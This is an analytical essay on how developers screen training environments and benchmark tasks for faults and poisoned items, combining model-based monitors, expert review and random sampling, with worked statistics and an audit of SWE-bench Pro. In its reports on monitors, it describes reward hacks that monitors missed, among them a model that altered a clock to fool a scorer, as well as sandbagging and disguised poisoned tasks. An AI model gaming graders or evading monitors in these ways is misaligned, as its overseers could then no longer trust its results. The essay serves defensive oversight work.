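Monitors can also miss tricks that their prompts don't mention. Kezendirane tested them on one such trick, adding irrelevant orders to the scope. Gemini flagged none of the first five cases and none of 25 new ones. It usually described the extra orders correctly but didn't connect them to the higher score, even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. The small model flagged all 25, but its explanations described actions that had never happened. An expert who checked those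 explanations against the log might well have dismissed the flags.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports a test of the monitoring the company used while training Claude Mythos Preview. A key component flagged about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to rate them as severe. The misses included hacks in which the model completed only the part of a task that the grader would check, and one in which it stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. Rewriting the hacks to disguise them lowered the detection rates. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for this test, so the result doesn't show how many flags its reviewers would face.

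### Anthropic's check before training

Anthropic also screened its environments before training Mythos Preview on them. The April 2026 update describes a process that looked for reward hacks and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. The process found numerous faults, which Anthropic fixed, but it missed some that the company learned of from the model's behaviour during training. Anthropic had not measured how effective the process was.

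A separate check looked for environments that might teach a model to seek power. An early version of Mythos Preview read information about how each environment worked and gave it a score out of 100. People then reviewed every environment that scored above 5, and the 0.3% that the model failed to score. The highest score was 18, and the reviewers found nothing concerning.

This is a small cascade with a low threshold, so it probably caught anything the model scored as even slightly suspicious. But Anthropic doesn't report trying the check on environments known to encourage power-seeking, so we can't tell whether those would have scored above 5. Thezvi adds that the check assumes the model being trained will do each task in the intended way. An environment with a harmless description could still reward unintended behavior.

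A newer and more specific figure comes from Anthropic's spring freeze, during which Anthropic flagged over 10% of environments. But very different screens can flag the same share. If 12% of environments are faulty, a screen that catches 80% of those and has a false positive rate of 0.5% flags 10% of all environments. If only 1% are faulty, a screen that catches half of those and has a false positive rate of 9.6% also flags 10%.

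The first case is closer to Anthropic's account, since the company put the flagged environments back only after fixing them, which suggests that most of the flags were correct. But we can't tell from this how many faulty environments the checks missed. If the checks flagged exactly 10% of the mix and every flag was correct, their sensitivity would be about 90% if 11% of the mix was faulty, but only a third if 30% was. Anthropic acknowledges that some flawed environments still get past its checks, but doesn't estimate how many.

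## How a cascade changes the chance of catching a bad task

Suppose 10 of the example's 50,000 tasks are bad and the developer can pay for 1,000 expert reviews. If experts read tasks at random, they have about a 15% chance of catching at least one bad task. If they read only tasks that a screen has flagged, the chance rises to about 96%, but only for faults the screen can detect. If the screen never flags the bad tasks, the chance is zero. Reviewing some tasks at random protects against that case, but each random review leaves one fewer for flagged tasks.

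### The formula

The screen flags a bad task with probability *s*, its sensitivity. Experts then read a share *a* of the flagged tasks, and an expert who reads a bad task recognises it with probability *r*. The cascade therefore catches a bad task with probability *rsa*.

With probability 1 − *s* the screen misses the task, and experts can find it only through a random sample of the unflagged pile. If they read a share *b* of that pile, this route has a chance of *r*(1 − *s*)*b*. A task can be in only one pile, so the chance of catching it is the sum:

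*c* = *r*[*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*]

Each bad task escapes with probability 1 − *c*. If the *K* bad tasks are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − *c*)^*K*, so the detection probability is

1 − (1 − *c*)^*K*

A screen with a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 2,508 of the 50,000 tasks. If all 1,000 reviews go to flagged tasks, *a* is 1,000 / 2,508, or 39.9%, and *b* is zero. With *r* = 0.8, *c* is 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.399, or 27.1%. The probability that all ten bad tasks escape is 0.729^10, or 4.2%, so the detection probability is 95.8%.

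Epidemiologists use nearly the same formula to plan disease surveillance. In *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020) multiply, for each risk group, the share of farms under surveillance by the chance of testing in time and the chance that the test works. They then average the results, weighting each group by its share of the risk. In the cascade, the risk groups are the flagged and unflagged piles, with weights *s* and 1 − *s*.

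One of their examples shows how much depends on those weights. It has ten monitored cattle herds, five among the 20 farms of a high-risk border zone and five among the country's other 1,000 farms. This plan has a 22% chance of detecting the first outbreak, compared with 0.93% for ten herds chosen at random. The 22% assumes that the first outbreak is ten times as likely to occur somewhere in the border zone as somewhere in the rest of the country. If instead each border farm were ten times as risky as each other farm, the zone would have only a sixth of the total risk, and the plan would detect about 4% of first outbreaks. A developer who overestimates *s* makes the same kind of mistake.

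### Four ways to spend 1,000 reviews

The table applies the formula to four policies. The two-flag policy uses two independent screens of the same quality. Experts read all of the roughly 132 tasks that both screens flag, then use the other 868 reviews on a random sample of the rest. In the last column, every screen misses all ten poisoned tasks, so *s* is zero.

| Policy | Flagged tasks read | Other tasks read | Chance of catching a given bad task | Detection if screens work as measured | Detection if the poison evades them |
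|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews random | 2% | 2% | 1.6% | 15% | 15% |
| All on one screen's flags | 39.9% | 0% | 27.1% | 96% | 0% |
| 800 on flags, 200 random | 31.9% | 0.42% | 21.7% | 91% | 3% |
| Both screens must flag, the rest random | 100% | 1.7% | 58.2% | Over 99% | 13% |

Flags help so much because a flagged task is about 107 times as likely to be bad as an unflagged one. Smaller differences in risk also matter. In an example from *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, which covers a disease of deer, animals in the high-risk group are five times as likely to be infected. The survey needs 17 samples if 80% of them come from that group, but 50 if only 10% do.

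The 80% recognition rate is an assumption, and probably optimistic, since the later audit of SWE-bench Verified suggested a rate closer to 50% even for honest mistakes. At 50%, the chance of catching a bad task falls to 10% for random review, 84% for flags alone and 77% for the 800/200 split, but stays at about 99% for the two-flag policy.

Small errors in *s* matter less when there are ten independent bad tasks. At a 5% false positive rate, METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking but only 78% of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Setting *s* to 78% instead of 87% lowers detection for the flags-only policy from 96% to 94%. A fault that the screen hardly ever flags is a greater danger, and even an obvious fault can be missed. In one of METR's transcripts, a model that was supposed to speed up some code changed the clock so that the scoring program would measure a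 thousandth of the real time. The monitor gave this run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and described the changes as "valid algorithmic optimizations".

### Two screens with the same blind spots

The figures for the two-flag policy assume independent screens. If the screens are correlated, both will wrongly flag more of the same tasks, which leaves experts fewer reviews for the random sample.

Medical data show how large this effect can be. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examines 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Among the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors were independent, about 11 people would have had two false positives, but 63 did. The first test missed one of the ten cancers, and the second missed that one and another. The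 errors of two different screens should overlap less than those of one test used twice, but independence is still a strong assumption.

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives the correction. The chance that both tests flag an infected animal is the product of their sensitivities plus a covariance, and the false positive rates need a similar term. For two screens with the same sensitivity *s* and a correlation of *ρ*, this makes the combined sensitivity

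*s*² + *ρs*(1 − *s*)

and the combined false positive rate *f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*). The next table gives the results for the two-flag policy, using the same correlation for good and bad tasks.

| Correlation between screens | Tasks that both flag | Random reviews left | Detection if screens work as measured | Detection if the poison evades them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 | 868 | Over 99% | 13% |
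| 0.3 | 845 | 155 | Over 99% | 3% |
| 0.56 | 1,463 | 0 | Over 99% | 0% |

Correlation between the screens does little harm for faults like those used to measure them. It raises the combined sensitivity, because the screens agree on more of the bad tasks. But it also causes more false alarms, which use up the random reviews and leave none above a correlation of about 0.37. The chance that both screens miss the same bad task rises too, from 2.25% with no correlation to 9.4% at a correlation of 0.56.

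The 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured how often language models erred on the same pairs when asked to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a separate bank of ten judges, built from five smaller open-weight models with two prompts each, the average correlation was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

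Buying the second screen from another developer may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, share more errors. But in Hossain and colleagues' data, frontier models from different providers were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models with one another (0.40). Pairing a frontier model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, however, so a screen built on one might be independent but too weak to be useful.

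A different type of model can also repeat the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two cheap classifiers that output only probabilities. On the cases that one classifier got wrong with the most confidence, 96% of ordinary language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% expected if the mistakes were independent. Cascades from a classifier to a language model saved money but were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

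These experiments concern text quality, so the correlations could be different for poisoned tasks. But they make it unsafe to assume zero correlation between two language models that read the same files. Choosing screens that react to different symptoms doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of two coronavirus tests, one for the virus and one for antibodies. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and the virus may be gone by then, so requiring both results to be positive could miss many infected people.

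### What each kind of review can guarantee

In a purely random review, *a* and *b* are equal, so *s* drops out of the formula and *c* is *ra*. This holds for any kind of fault, including one that nobody has thought of, as long as the expert recognises it on reading the task. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which describes how to audit the items that a filter excludes, uses the same principle. The probabilities in its guarantees come only from the random choice of the audit sample, so the guarantees hold even if the filter is poor.

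A cascade with no random share has a narrower guarantee, because its 96% applies only to faults like those used to measure the screen's sensitivity. Knowing that a screen caught 85% of lenient tests is little help in predicting whether it will catch an odd phrase in an instruction.

The guarantee for a random sample also depends on who draws it, because a supplier could draw several samples and show the developer only the cleanest. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculate the effect on a 10% sample of 1,000 items, ten of them bad. A single honest draw contains no bad items 35% of the time. If the supplier secretly draws five samples, at least one contains no bad items 88% of the time. In their solution, the supplier commits to a fixed list of items before a public source of random numbers selects the sample.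 A developer that already has all the tasks can avoid the problem by drawing the sample itself.

Experts may also be less alert when reviewing random tasks, because almost everything they read is fine. In the running example, about one flagged task in 295 is bad, compared with one unflagged task in 32,000. The study *You shall not pass* found that people checking photo identification made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer, even when it made up 20% of the total. If *r* is 80% for flagged tasks but only 50% for random ones, the two-flag policy's 13% falls to about 8%. Mixing flagged and random tasks without telling reviewers which are which might keep them equally careful with both. However, reviewers would then have to work without the screen's evidence, which could make flagged faults harder to recognise.

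### The ceiling for a single bad task

If the collection has only one bad task, the 1,000 reviews have a 1.6% chance of catching it when all the tasks reviewed are chosen at random, 27% when all are chosen from one screen's flags, and 58% under the two-flag policy. A larger budget raises the flags-only chance until experts have read every flagged task. At that point, *a* is 1 and the chance is *sr*, here 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%.

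Reaching that ceiling takes about 2,500 reviews. After that, more reviews of flagged tasks can help only if they raise *r*, for example because a second expert rereads the tasks. To raise the other factor, the developer has to lower the screen's threshold, add a different screen or start reading unflagged tasks. Cameron and colleagues give the same warning about disease surveillance, where an outbreak in a low-risk area may go undetected if planners leave those areas out.

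Random review can reach a higher maximum chance of catching a bad task, 80% (the value of *r*), but only if reviewers read all 50,000 tasks. Matching the screen's maximum of 68% takes 42,500 random reviews, 17 times the number of flagged tasks. When there is only one bad task to find, the screen is well worth having despite its lower maximum.

### When the bad tasks are copies

With ten independent bad tasks, it's very unlikely that the screen misses all of them. But an attacker might use one disguise ten times, in which case the screen could flag all ten or miss all ten. The flags-only policy then has a detection probability of

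*s*[1 − (1 − *ra*)^*K*]

or 0.85 × 0.978, which is 83% instead of 96%. A larger *K* brings the part in brackets closer to 1, but the total can never exceed *s*, or 85%. If the experts also all recognise the disguise or all miss it, the ceiling falls to *sr*, or 68%, as if there were only one bad task.

The next table assumes that the screen gives every copy of a task the same result, but that experts recognise each copy independently. The last column uses 200 because Guo and colleagues used 200 poisoned items in their backdoor attacks.

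| Policy | 10 independent bad tasks | 10 copies | 200 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews random | 15% | 15% | 96% |
| All on one screen's flags | 96% | 83% | 85% |
| 800 on flags, 200 random | 91% | 81% | 92% |
| Both screens must flag, the rest random | Over 99% | 76% | 98% |

The two-flag policy loses the most when there are ten copies. Both screens have to detect the disguise the copies share, which happens 72% of the time, and the random reviews add only about four percentage points. If both screens have checked every task, the developer can instead use the spare reviews on tasks that only one screen flagged. That raises detection of ten copies to about 93% but leaves no random sample. It also requires running the second screen on all 50,000 tasks. If that screen is an agent that attacks each task, this costs $500,000, more than the $300,000 for the 1,000 expert reviews.

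With 200 copies of a disguised task, random review does better than flags alone because the sample could include any of the copies, while the screen has only one chance to detect the disguise. Karamuk and colleagues show that the chance of sampling a bad item depends mainly on the share of items sampled and the number of bad ones, and very little on the size of the collection. If an auditor samples each item with a probability of 10%, the chance of including at least one bad item is more than 99% when there are fifty, but only 10% when there is one.

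A modest random sample can therefore catch an attacker who needs hundreds of poisoned tasks, but an attacker with only a few is hard to catch without a good screen. Reviewing 100 flagged tasks and 900 random ones would have a 99% chance of success against 200 copies of a bad task, but only a 26% chance against ten independent bad tasks, even if the screen worked as measured.

### Dividing the budget

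The best-known rule for dividing checks between suspects comes from airport security. Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* considers a single offender in a population of *N* people. Person *i* is the offender with probability *p*ᵢ, and each check selects that person with probability *q*ᵢ. If *i* is the offender, finding them takes 1/*q*ᵢ checks on average, so the average over all possible offenders is the sum of *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ. That sum is smallest when each *q*ᵢ is proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ. As Scientific American's *Face Value* explains, someone nine times as suspicious should face three times as many checks.

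Press assumes that the checkpoint keeps no record of whom it has already checked, so heavy profiling wastes effort by stopping the same innocent people repeatedly. A developer, however, has a list of tasks and can cross off each one after review. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) treats this case separately, because an inspector with a full list can choose the order of inspection.

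The difference is large in the running example. Suppose there is one bad task, the screen flags it with probability 85%, and the expert always recognises it. The average number of reviews needed to find it is:

- 50,000 if each review picks a task at random and may repeat earlier ones
- 50,000 if the chance of picking a task is proportional to its probability of being bad
- about 17,000 under the square-root rule
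- 5,000 if experts read the flagged tasks first, then the others, without repeats

If the developer trusts *s*, it should therefore read the flagged tasks first. The square-root rule is one example of a more cautious split, and the next table shows its results for the 1,000 reviews and ten independent bad tasks.

| Flagged reviews | Random reviews | Detection if the screen works as measured | Detection if the poison evades it |
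|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 96% | 0% |
| 850 | 150 | 93% | 2.5% |
| 800 | 200 | 91% | 3% |
| 500 | 500 | 77% | 8% |
| 354 (square-root rule) | 646 | 64% | 10% |

Moving the first 200 reviews from flagged tasks to the random sample lowers the chance of catching a bad task by about four percentage points. Moving the next 300 lowers it by another 14, because each review taken from the flagged tasks matters more than the last. *Risk-Based Sampling* (2015), on food safety and animal and plant health, compares this kind of decision to choosing an investment portfolio.

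When *s* is uncertain, a practical rule is to buy enough flagged reviews to reach a target, even if *s* is at the low end of its plausible range, and make the rest random. If *F* is the number of flagged tasks and *T* the target, the number of flagged reviews needed is about

*F*[1 − (1 − *T*)^(1/*K*)] / (*rs*)

To reach a target of 90% with ten independent bad tasks, the developer needs 759 reviews of flagged tasks if *s* is 85%, which leaves 241 for the random sample. If *s* might be as low as 70%, the developer needs 921 and has 79 left. If it might be 60%, the developer can't reach the target, because even using all 1,000 reviews on flagged tasks gives only 88%. The developer must accept a lower target or pay for more reviews.

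The developer also has to choose *K*, the smallest number of bad tasks it wants to be reasonably sure of noticing. With *K* = 20 and *s* = 85%, reviewing about 400 flagged tasks is enough. The rule works best with two fairly independent screens. Even if each has a sensitivity of only 70%, reading every task that both flag takes about 130 reviews and gives a 99% chance of a catch. If the bad tasks are ten copies of one poison, though, no number of flagged reviews can raise the chance of a catch to 90% when *s* is 85%.

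The developer could also begin with a small test and divide the remaining reviews according to the result. *PairAudit* (2026) describes a similar method for a classifier that lists uncertain cases for human review. The first step is to review some items outside the list, and the second is to decide whether to replace part of it. The test reviews count towards the same fixed budget, even if the list doesn't change.

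This is sensible for common faults but would reveal little about rare sabotage. If experts read 400 flagged tasks from the running example, they have a 32% chance of finding nothing, even if the screen works exactly as measured. If they found nothing, the developer could not tell whether the screen was failing, the reviewers had been unlucky or the collection contained no bad tasks.

### Whether to fix a random share

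A fixed random share reserves part of every budget, perhaps 10 or 20%, for unflagged tasks. The main argument against it is that most of those reviews find nothing. In the running example, 200 random reviews cost $60,000 and have about a 0.5% chance of catching a bad task if the screen works as measured. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) makes a similar objection to random checks of card payments, which can fall on cases where the classifier's confidence is already very high. It also describes checking the cases where the classifier's confidence is lowest. For training tasks, that would mean reviewing those just below the screen's threshold, which could find ordinary near misses but not a poisoned task that the screen scores as completely harmless.

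The random share is also hard to justify by its effect on a single review. Replacing 200 of the 1,000 flagged reviews with random ones lowers the chance of a catch by 4.4 percentage points if the screen works and raises it by 3.3 if the poison evades the screen. If the developer only wants the best chance of a catch, the change is worthwhile only when the developer believes evasion is more than 57% likely.

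But finding a bad task in the random sample is more useful than finding one among the flags. In both cases, experts can remove the task and look for others like it. A find in the random sample also shows them that the screen has missed something, so the developer can search the rest of the collection for the same fault. Without random reviews, the screen might go on missing that fault indefinitely.

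Insurers face this problem with fraudulent claims. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims its model rates as most suspicious and updates the model with the results. In their simulations, the model could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims the insurer investigated. The model did learn it when the insurer chose claims at random, with probabilities proportional to the predicted risk. The same method would put about 850 of the 1,000 reviews on flagged tasks and 150 on the others. Revelas and colleagues also point out that completely random selection tends to be poor at detecting fraud, so they argue for a mixture.

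Repeated small random samples also become more likely to catch a bad task over time. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, on a parasite in Sweden, Finland and Norway, combines separate samples by multiplying their chances of missing the parasite. Suppose a developer buys 50,000 tasks a month, and each month's batch contains ten poisoned tasks that evade the screen. With 200 random reviews per batch, the chance of catching at least one poisoned task is 3.3% in a month and 33% in a year. If an attacker instead hides 200 copies in a single batch, the chance of catching at least one that month is 49%.

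Reserving a share of reviews for randomly chosen unflagged tasks is much easier to justify when faults are common. If 10% of the 50,000 tasks are bad and the screen misses 15% of those, 200 such reviews should include three or four bad tasks. For rare sabotage, a developer with one screen could reasonably keep the random share at 10 to 20%, since larger shares quickly reduce the chance of catching the sabotage that the screen can detect. The random share can be much larger if the developer has two screens and enough reviews to read everything they flag with some left over.

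## Measuring what the screen missed

A developer can't learn a screen's sensitivity by reading only the tasks it flags. Suppose experts read all 2,508 flagged tasks in the running example and confirm eight bad ones. The screen's sensitivity is 100% if there are no other bad tasks in the collection, but only 10% if there are another 72 among the unflagged tasks. The calculations above use an assumed sensitivity of 85%, which the developer can check only by finding out how many bad tasks the screen missed.

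### Verification bias

Doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone whose screening test was normal, so researchers learn little about the cancers that the test missed. The resulting distortion in estimates of the test's accuracy is called verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans represent 400, so their 5 cancers represent 50. Likewise, the 50 cancers found among patients with abnormal scans represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117,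 or 57%.

Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. It assumes that only the screening result influenced which cases were checked. Experts reviewing tasks break this assumption if they pick unflagged tasks that look odd to them, but not if they pick unflagged tasks at random.

Precision is easier to measure than the miss rate. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the estimate of precision stays unbiased as long as the choice of which cases to check depends only on the test result. A developer who reads a random sample of flags can therefore report precision accurately and still not know what the screen missed.

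When few misses turn up, even the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on each one. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

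The problem is worse in the running example because bad tasks are so rare. Suppose experts confirm eight bad tasks among the flagged ones, then read 200 random unflagged tasks and find no bad ones. The screen's estimated sensitivity is 100%. But 200 clean reviews can't rule out a bad-task rate of 1.5% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, about 700 of the unflagged tasks would be bad, and the screen's sensitivity would be about 1%.

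### Two-phase sampling

The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the theory of double sampling in 1938. *Note on the double sampling method* (Kono, 1950) summarises the procedure. The researcher first makes a cheap measurement on a large sample and uses the results to sort the items into groups, then takes a random sample from each group and makes the expensive measurement only on those items. In a cascade, the screen is the cheap measurement, the groups are the flagged and unflagged tasks, and the expert's verdict is the expensive measurement.

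Let *F* be the number of flagged tasks, of which experts review *m* and find *x* bad. Let *U* be the number of unflagged tasks, of which they review *n* and find *y* bad. The estimated number of bad tasks is

*F* × *x*/*m* + *U* × *y*/*n*

The estimated sensitivity is the first term divided by the sum. If *p*₁ = *x*/*m* and *p*₀ = *y*/*n* are the bad shares in the two samples, the 95% margin of error on the total is about

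1.96 × √(*F*² *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*m* + *U*² *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

This approximation is poor when *y* is below about five, and an exact interval is then safer.

*TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) used this design to collect reports of one kind of bug in AI compilers. Language models screened 7,509 public reports and excluded 6,729. People confirmed 264 of the other 780 as relevant. Two reviewers then read 600 random exclusions without seeing the models' decisions and found four relevant reports. Scaling that rate to all 6,729 exclusions gives about 45 missed reports and a sensitivity of 85.5%. The exact 95% interval for the number missed is 14 to 111, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 70% and 95%.

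The team drew the 600 exclusions in three batches of 200, which contained zero, three and one missed reports. Used alone, these batches would have given sensitivity estimates of 100%, 72% and 89%, respectively.

Scaling a review sample up to all transcripts can greatly change a scanner's estimated sensitivity. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built model-based scanners to find faulty tasks in transcripts. For each benchmark, they aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts. One scanner, for unclear answer formats, flagged 14 of the 20 cases that reviewers confirmed, or 70%. But each unflagged transcript in the sample represented many more transcripts than each flagged one, and after weighting, the scanner's sensitivity was 25% (interval 13% to 51%). Another, for broken tools, flagged nine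 of ten confirmed cases, but its weighted sensitivity was 74% (interval 42% to 100%).

These intervals are wide because the reviewers confirmed few faults. Mohl and colleagues calculated that a usable estimate needs about 100 confirmed faults. If 10% of transcripts have the fault, reviewers would need to read about 1,000 transcripts at random to find that many. They didn't reach 100 for any of their four fault types, even though they deliberately reviewed a large share of the flagged transcripts.

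Reviewers' mistakes affect the two estimates differently. If experts recognise half of the bad tasks among both the flagged and the unflagged tasks, the estimated total is half the true number, but the estimated sensitivity is still correct because the errors cancel. The errors don't cancel if seeing the screen's evidence helps experts recognise more of the flagged bad tasks. If they recognise 80% of those but only 50% of the unflagged ones, a true sensitivity of 85% will appear to be 90%. Mohl and colleagues let their reviewers see the scanners' output, which could have had this effect. Hiding the output, as *TensorBound* did, is safer for the part of the review that measures the screen.

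### Dividing the reviews between the piles

Neyman also gave a rule for dividing the expensive measurements between groups. The number of reviews in each group should be proportional to

group size × standard deviation / √(cost per review)

For a yes-or-no verdict, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of the group that is bad. Experts should therefore review more tasks from a group if it is large, if its verdicts vary a lot or if its tasks are cheap to review. *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata* notes that several earlier statisticians had found the same result, starting with Gram in 1883.

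Take the earlier case in which 10% of the 50,000 tasks are bad and the screen flags 6,500, about 65% of them correctly. To find the bad share of the other 43,500, the developer can use a formula from *Auditing the Judge* (2026). If experts review everything the screen flags, the share of bad items among those they don't review is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share of tasks flagged, here 13%. The result is 1.7%, or 750 tasks. Once *p* and *q* are known, this share and the sensitivity each determine the other. A supplier who reports both has therefore given one piece of evidence about the screen instead of two.

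If every review costs the same, Neyman's rule allocates 353 of 1,000 reviews to flagged tasks and 647 to unflagged ones. The table compares this split with the 800/200 split from the previous section and with one proportional to pile size.

| Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Missed tasks found, on average | 95% margin on the 5,000 bad tasks | 95% margin on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
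| 800 | 200 | 3 | ±810 | ±13 points |
| 353 (Neyman's rule) | 647 | 11 | ±540 | ±7.5 points |
| 130 (proportional) | 870 | 15 | ±650 | ±6.6 points |

Neyman's rule gives the best estimate of the total. The proportional split gives a slightly better estimate of the screen's sensitivity, because the main uncertainty there is how many bad tasks the screen missed. The 800/200 split is good for catching bad tasks but gives a poor estimate of sensitivity. A developer who wants both could use the 800/200 split for ordinary batches and occasionally use all of a batch's reviews for measurement.

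If a flagged task takes six hours to review because the expert has to reproduce the fault, and an unflagged one takes three, the rule shifts reviews further towards unflagged tasks. A budget of 3,000 hours then covers 218 flagged reviews and 564 unflagged ones.

The rule depends on the share of bad items in each pile, which the developer doesn't yet know. One solution is to review in several waves and use the results of each to plan the next. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) gives confidence intervals that remain valid for large samples when the plan changes in this way. The method requires every item to have some chance of review in every wave. If the developer stops sampling a group that looks clean, no formula can correct for any bad items in it.

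### Prediction-powered inference

Two-phase sampling treats a screen's output as a way to sort tasks. Prediction-powered inference treats it as a guess at the expert's verdict and uses a random sample to correct the guesses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

(average prediction over all items) − (average of prediction minus true value, over the reviewed items)

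The correction works no matter how biased the model is, as long as the reviewed items are a random sample and the experts' verdicts are right. The method generalises older survey techniques, and for averages it is identical to one of them, the difference estimator.

In the collection where 10% of tasks are bad, the screen flags 13% of tasks. If each flag counts as a prediction of 1 and each unflagged task as 0, the average prediction is 13%. Experts then read 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the whole collection and find 100 bad ones. The screen missed 15 of these and wrongly flagged 45 good tasks, so it overcounts by 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 13% − 3% = 10%.

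The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²(prediction − verdict)/*n* + σ²(prediction)/*N*)

where σ² is the variance, *n* the number of reviewed tasks and *N* the size of the collection. Here the margin is ±1.5 points, compared with ±1.9 if the developer ignores the screen and uses only the 1,000 verdicts.

A later version multiplies each prediction by a weight, λ, before using it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the verdicts alone. In this example the best λ is about 0.64, which reduces the margin to ±1.3 points, or ±650 tasks, the same as for the proportional split in the table.

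The method does little for rare sabotage. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) show in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* that a cheap rater is useful only if its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the expert's ratings. The exact limit is slightly lower and depends on the two raters' costs. For yes-or-no verdicts, the mean squared error is the share of tasks the screen gets wrong. The screen does help at a prevalence of 10%, where it gets 6% of tasks wrong and the variance is 9%.

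With 10 bad tasks in 50,000, the screen still gets 5% of tasks wrong, but the variance is only 0.02%. Using its raw flags as predictions would make the interval about 15 times as wide as ignoring them. The best λ is then about 0.003, which almost leaves the screen out. The flags are of almost no use for counting the bad tasks, but they are still very useful for finding them, because an expert can discard a false alarm after reading it.

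The 2025 paper also suggests choosing tasks for review with probability proportional to the square root of the screen's expected squared error. Experts then read more of the tasks on which the screen has low confidence. This can save many reviews when some tasks are much harder to judge than others, but only if the screen's confidence predicts its mistakes well.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken.

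OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, agents built on its Codex coding model ran tests and inspected each task's repository several times. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They had to reach their own view from the instruction, tests and reference fix before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken.

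The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a fault that reviewers could have found in a task from the OpenLibrary project. The instruction requires a single space, but the hidden test checks for two, so a model that follows the instruction fails.

The filter's precision was high. The agents counted 70% of the flagged tasks as broken, and the engineers counted 87%. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. The agents' count amounts to 27% of the benchmark and the engineers' to 34%. From these figures, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

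But OpenAI reports no expert review of the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the 30% estimate is based on the assumption that all of them are sound. The next table uses the engineers' count to show how the estimate would change if some of them were broken.

| Share of the 445 unflagged tasks that are broken | Missed tasks | Filter's sensitivity | Share of all 731 tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|
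| 0% | 0 | 100% | 34% |
| 5% | 22 | 92% | 37% |
| 20% | 89 | 74% | 46% |
| 40% | 178 | 58% | 58% |

There is good reason to doubt the top row. Engineers fixed or withdrew 480 tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2, and at least 194 of them must have passed OpenAI's filter. That is 44% of the tasks the filter didn't flag. Many of those changes may have been small repairs to tasks that OpenAI would have considered usable, so the true share of unflagged tasks that were broken could be much lower, though it is unlikely to be zero.

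The filter could also have missed a whole type of fault. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, had already dropped the benchmark in June. The Decoder reports that some models were copying the correct solution from a project's commit history. That problem fits none of OpenAI's four categories, which are strict tests, vague instructions, lenient tests and misleading instructions.

Lenient tests matter most for training because a model can exploit them to reward hack. OpenAI's two reviews also differed most on this fault. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%, or about 30. A developer who relied on the agents would have had no warning of lenient tests in more than half of those 69 tasks, though it might have removed some of them for other reasons.

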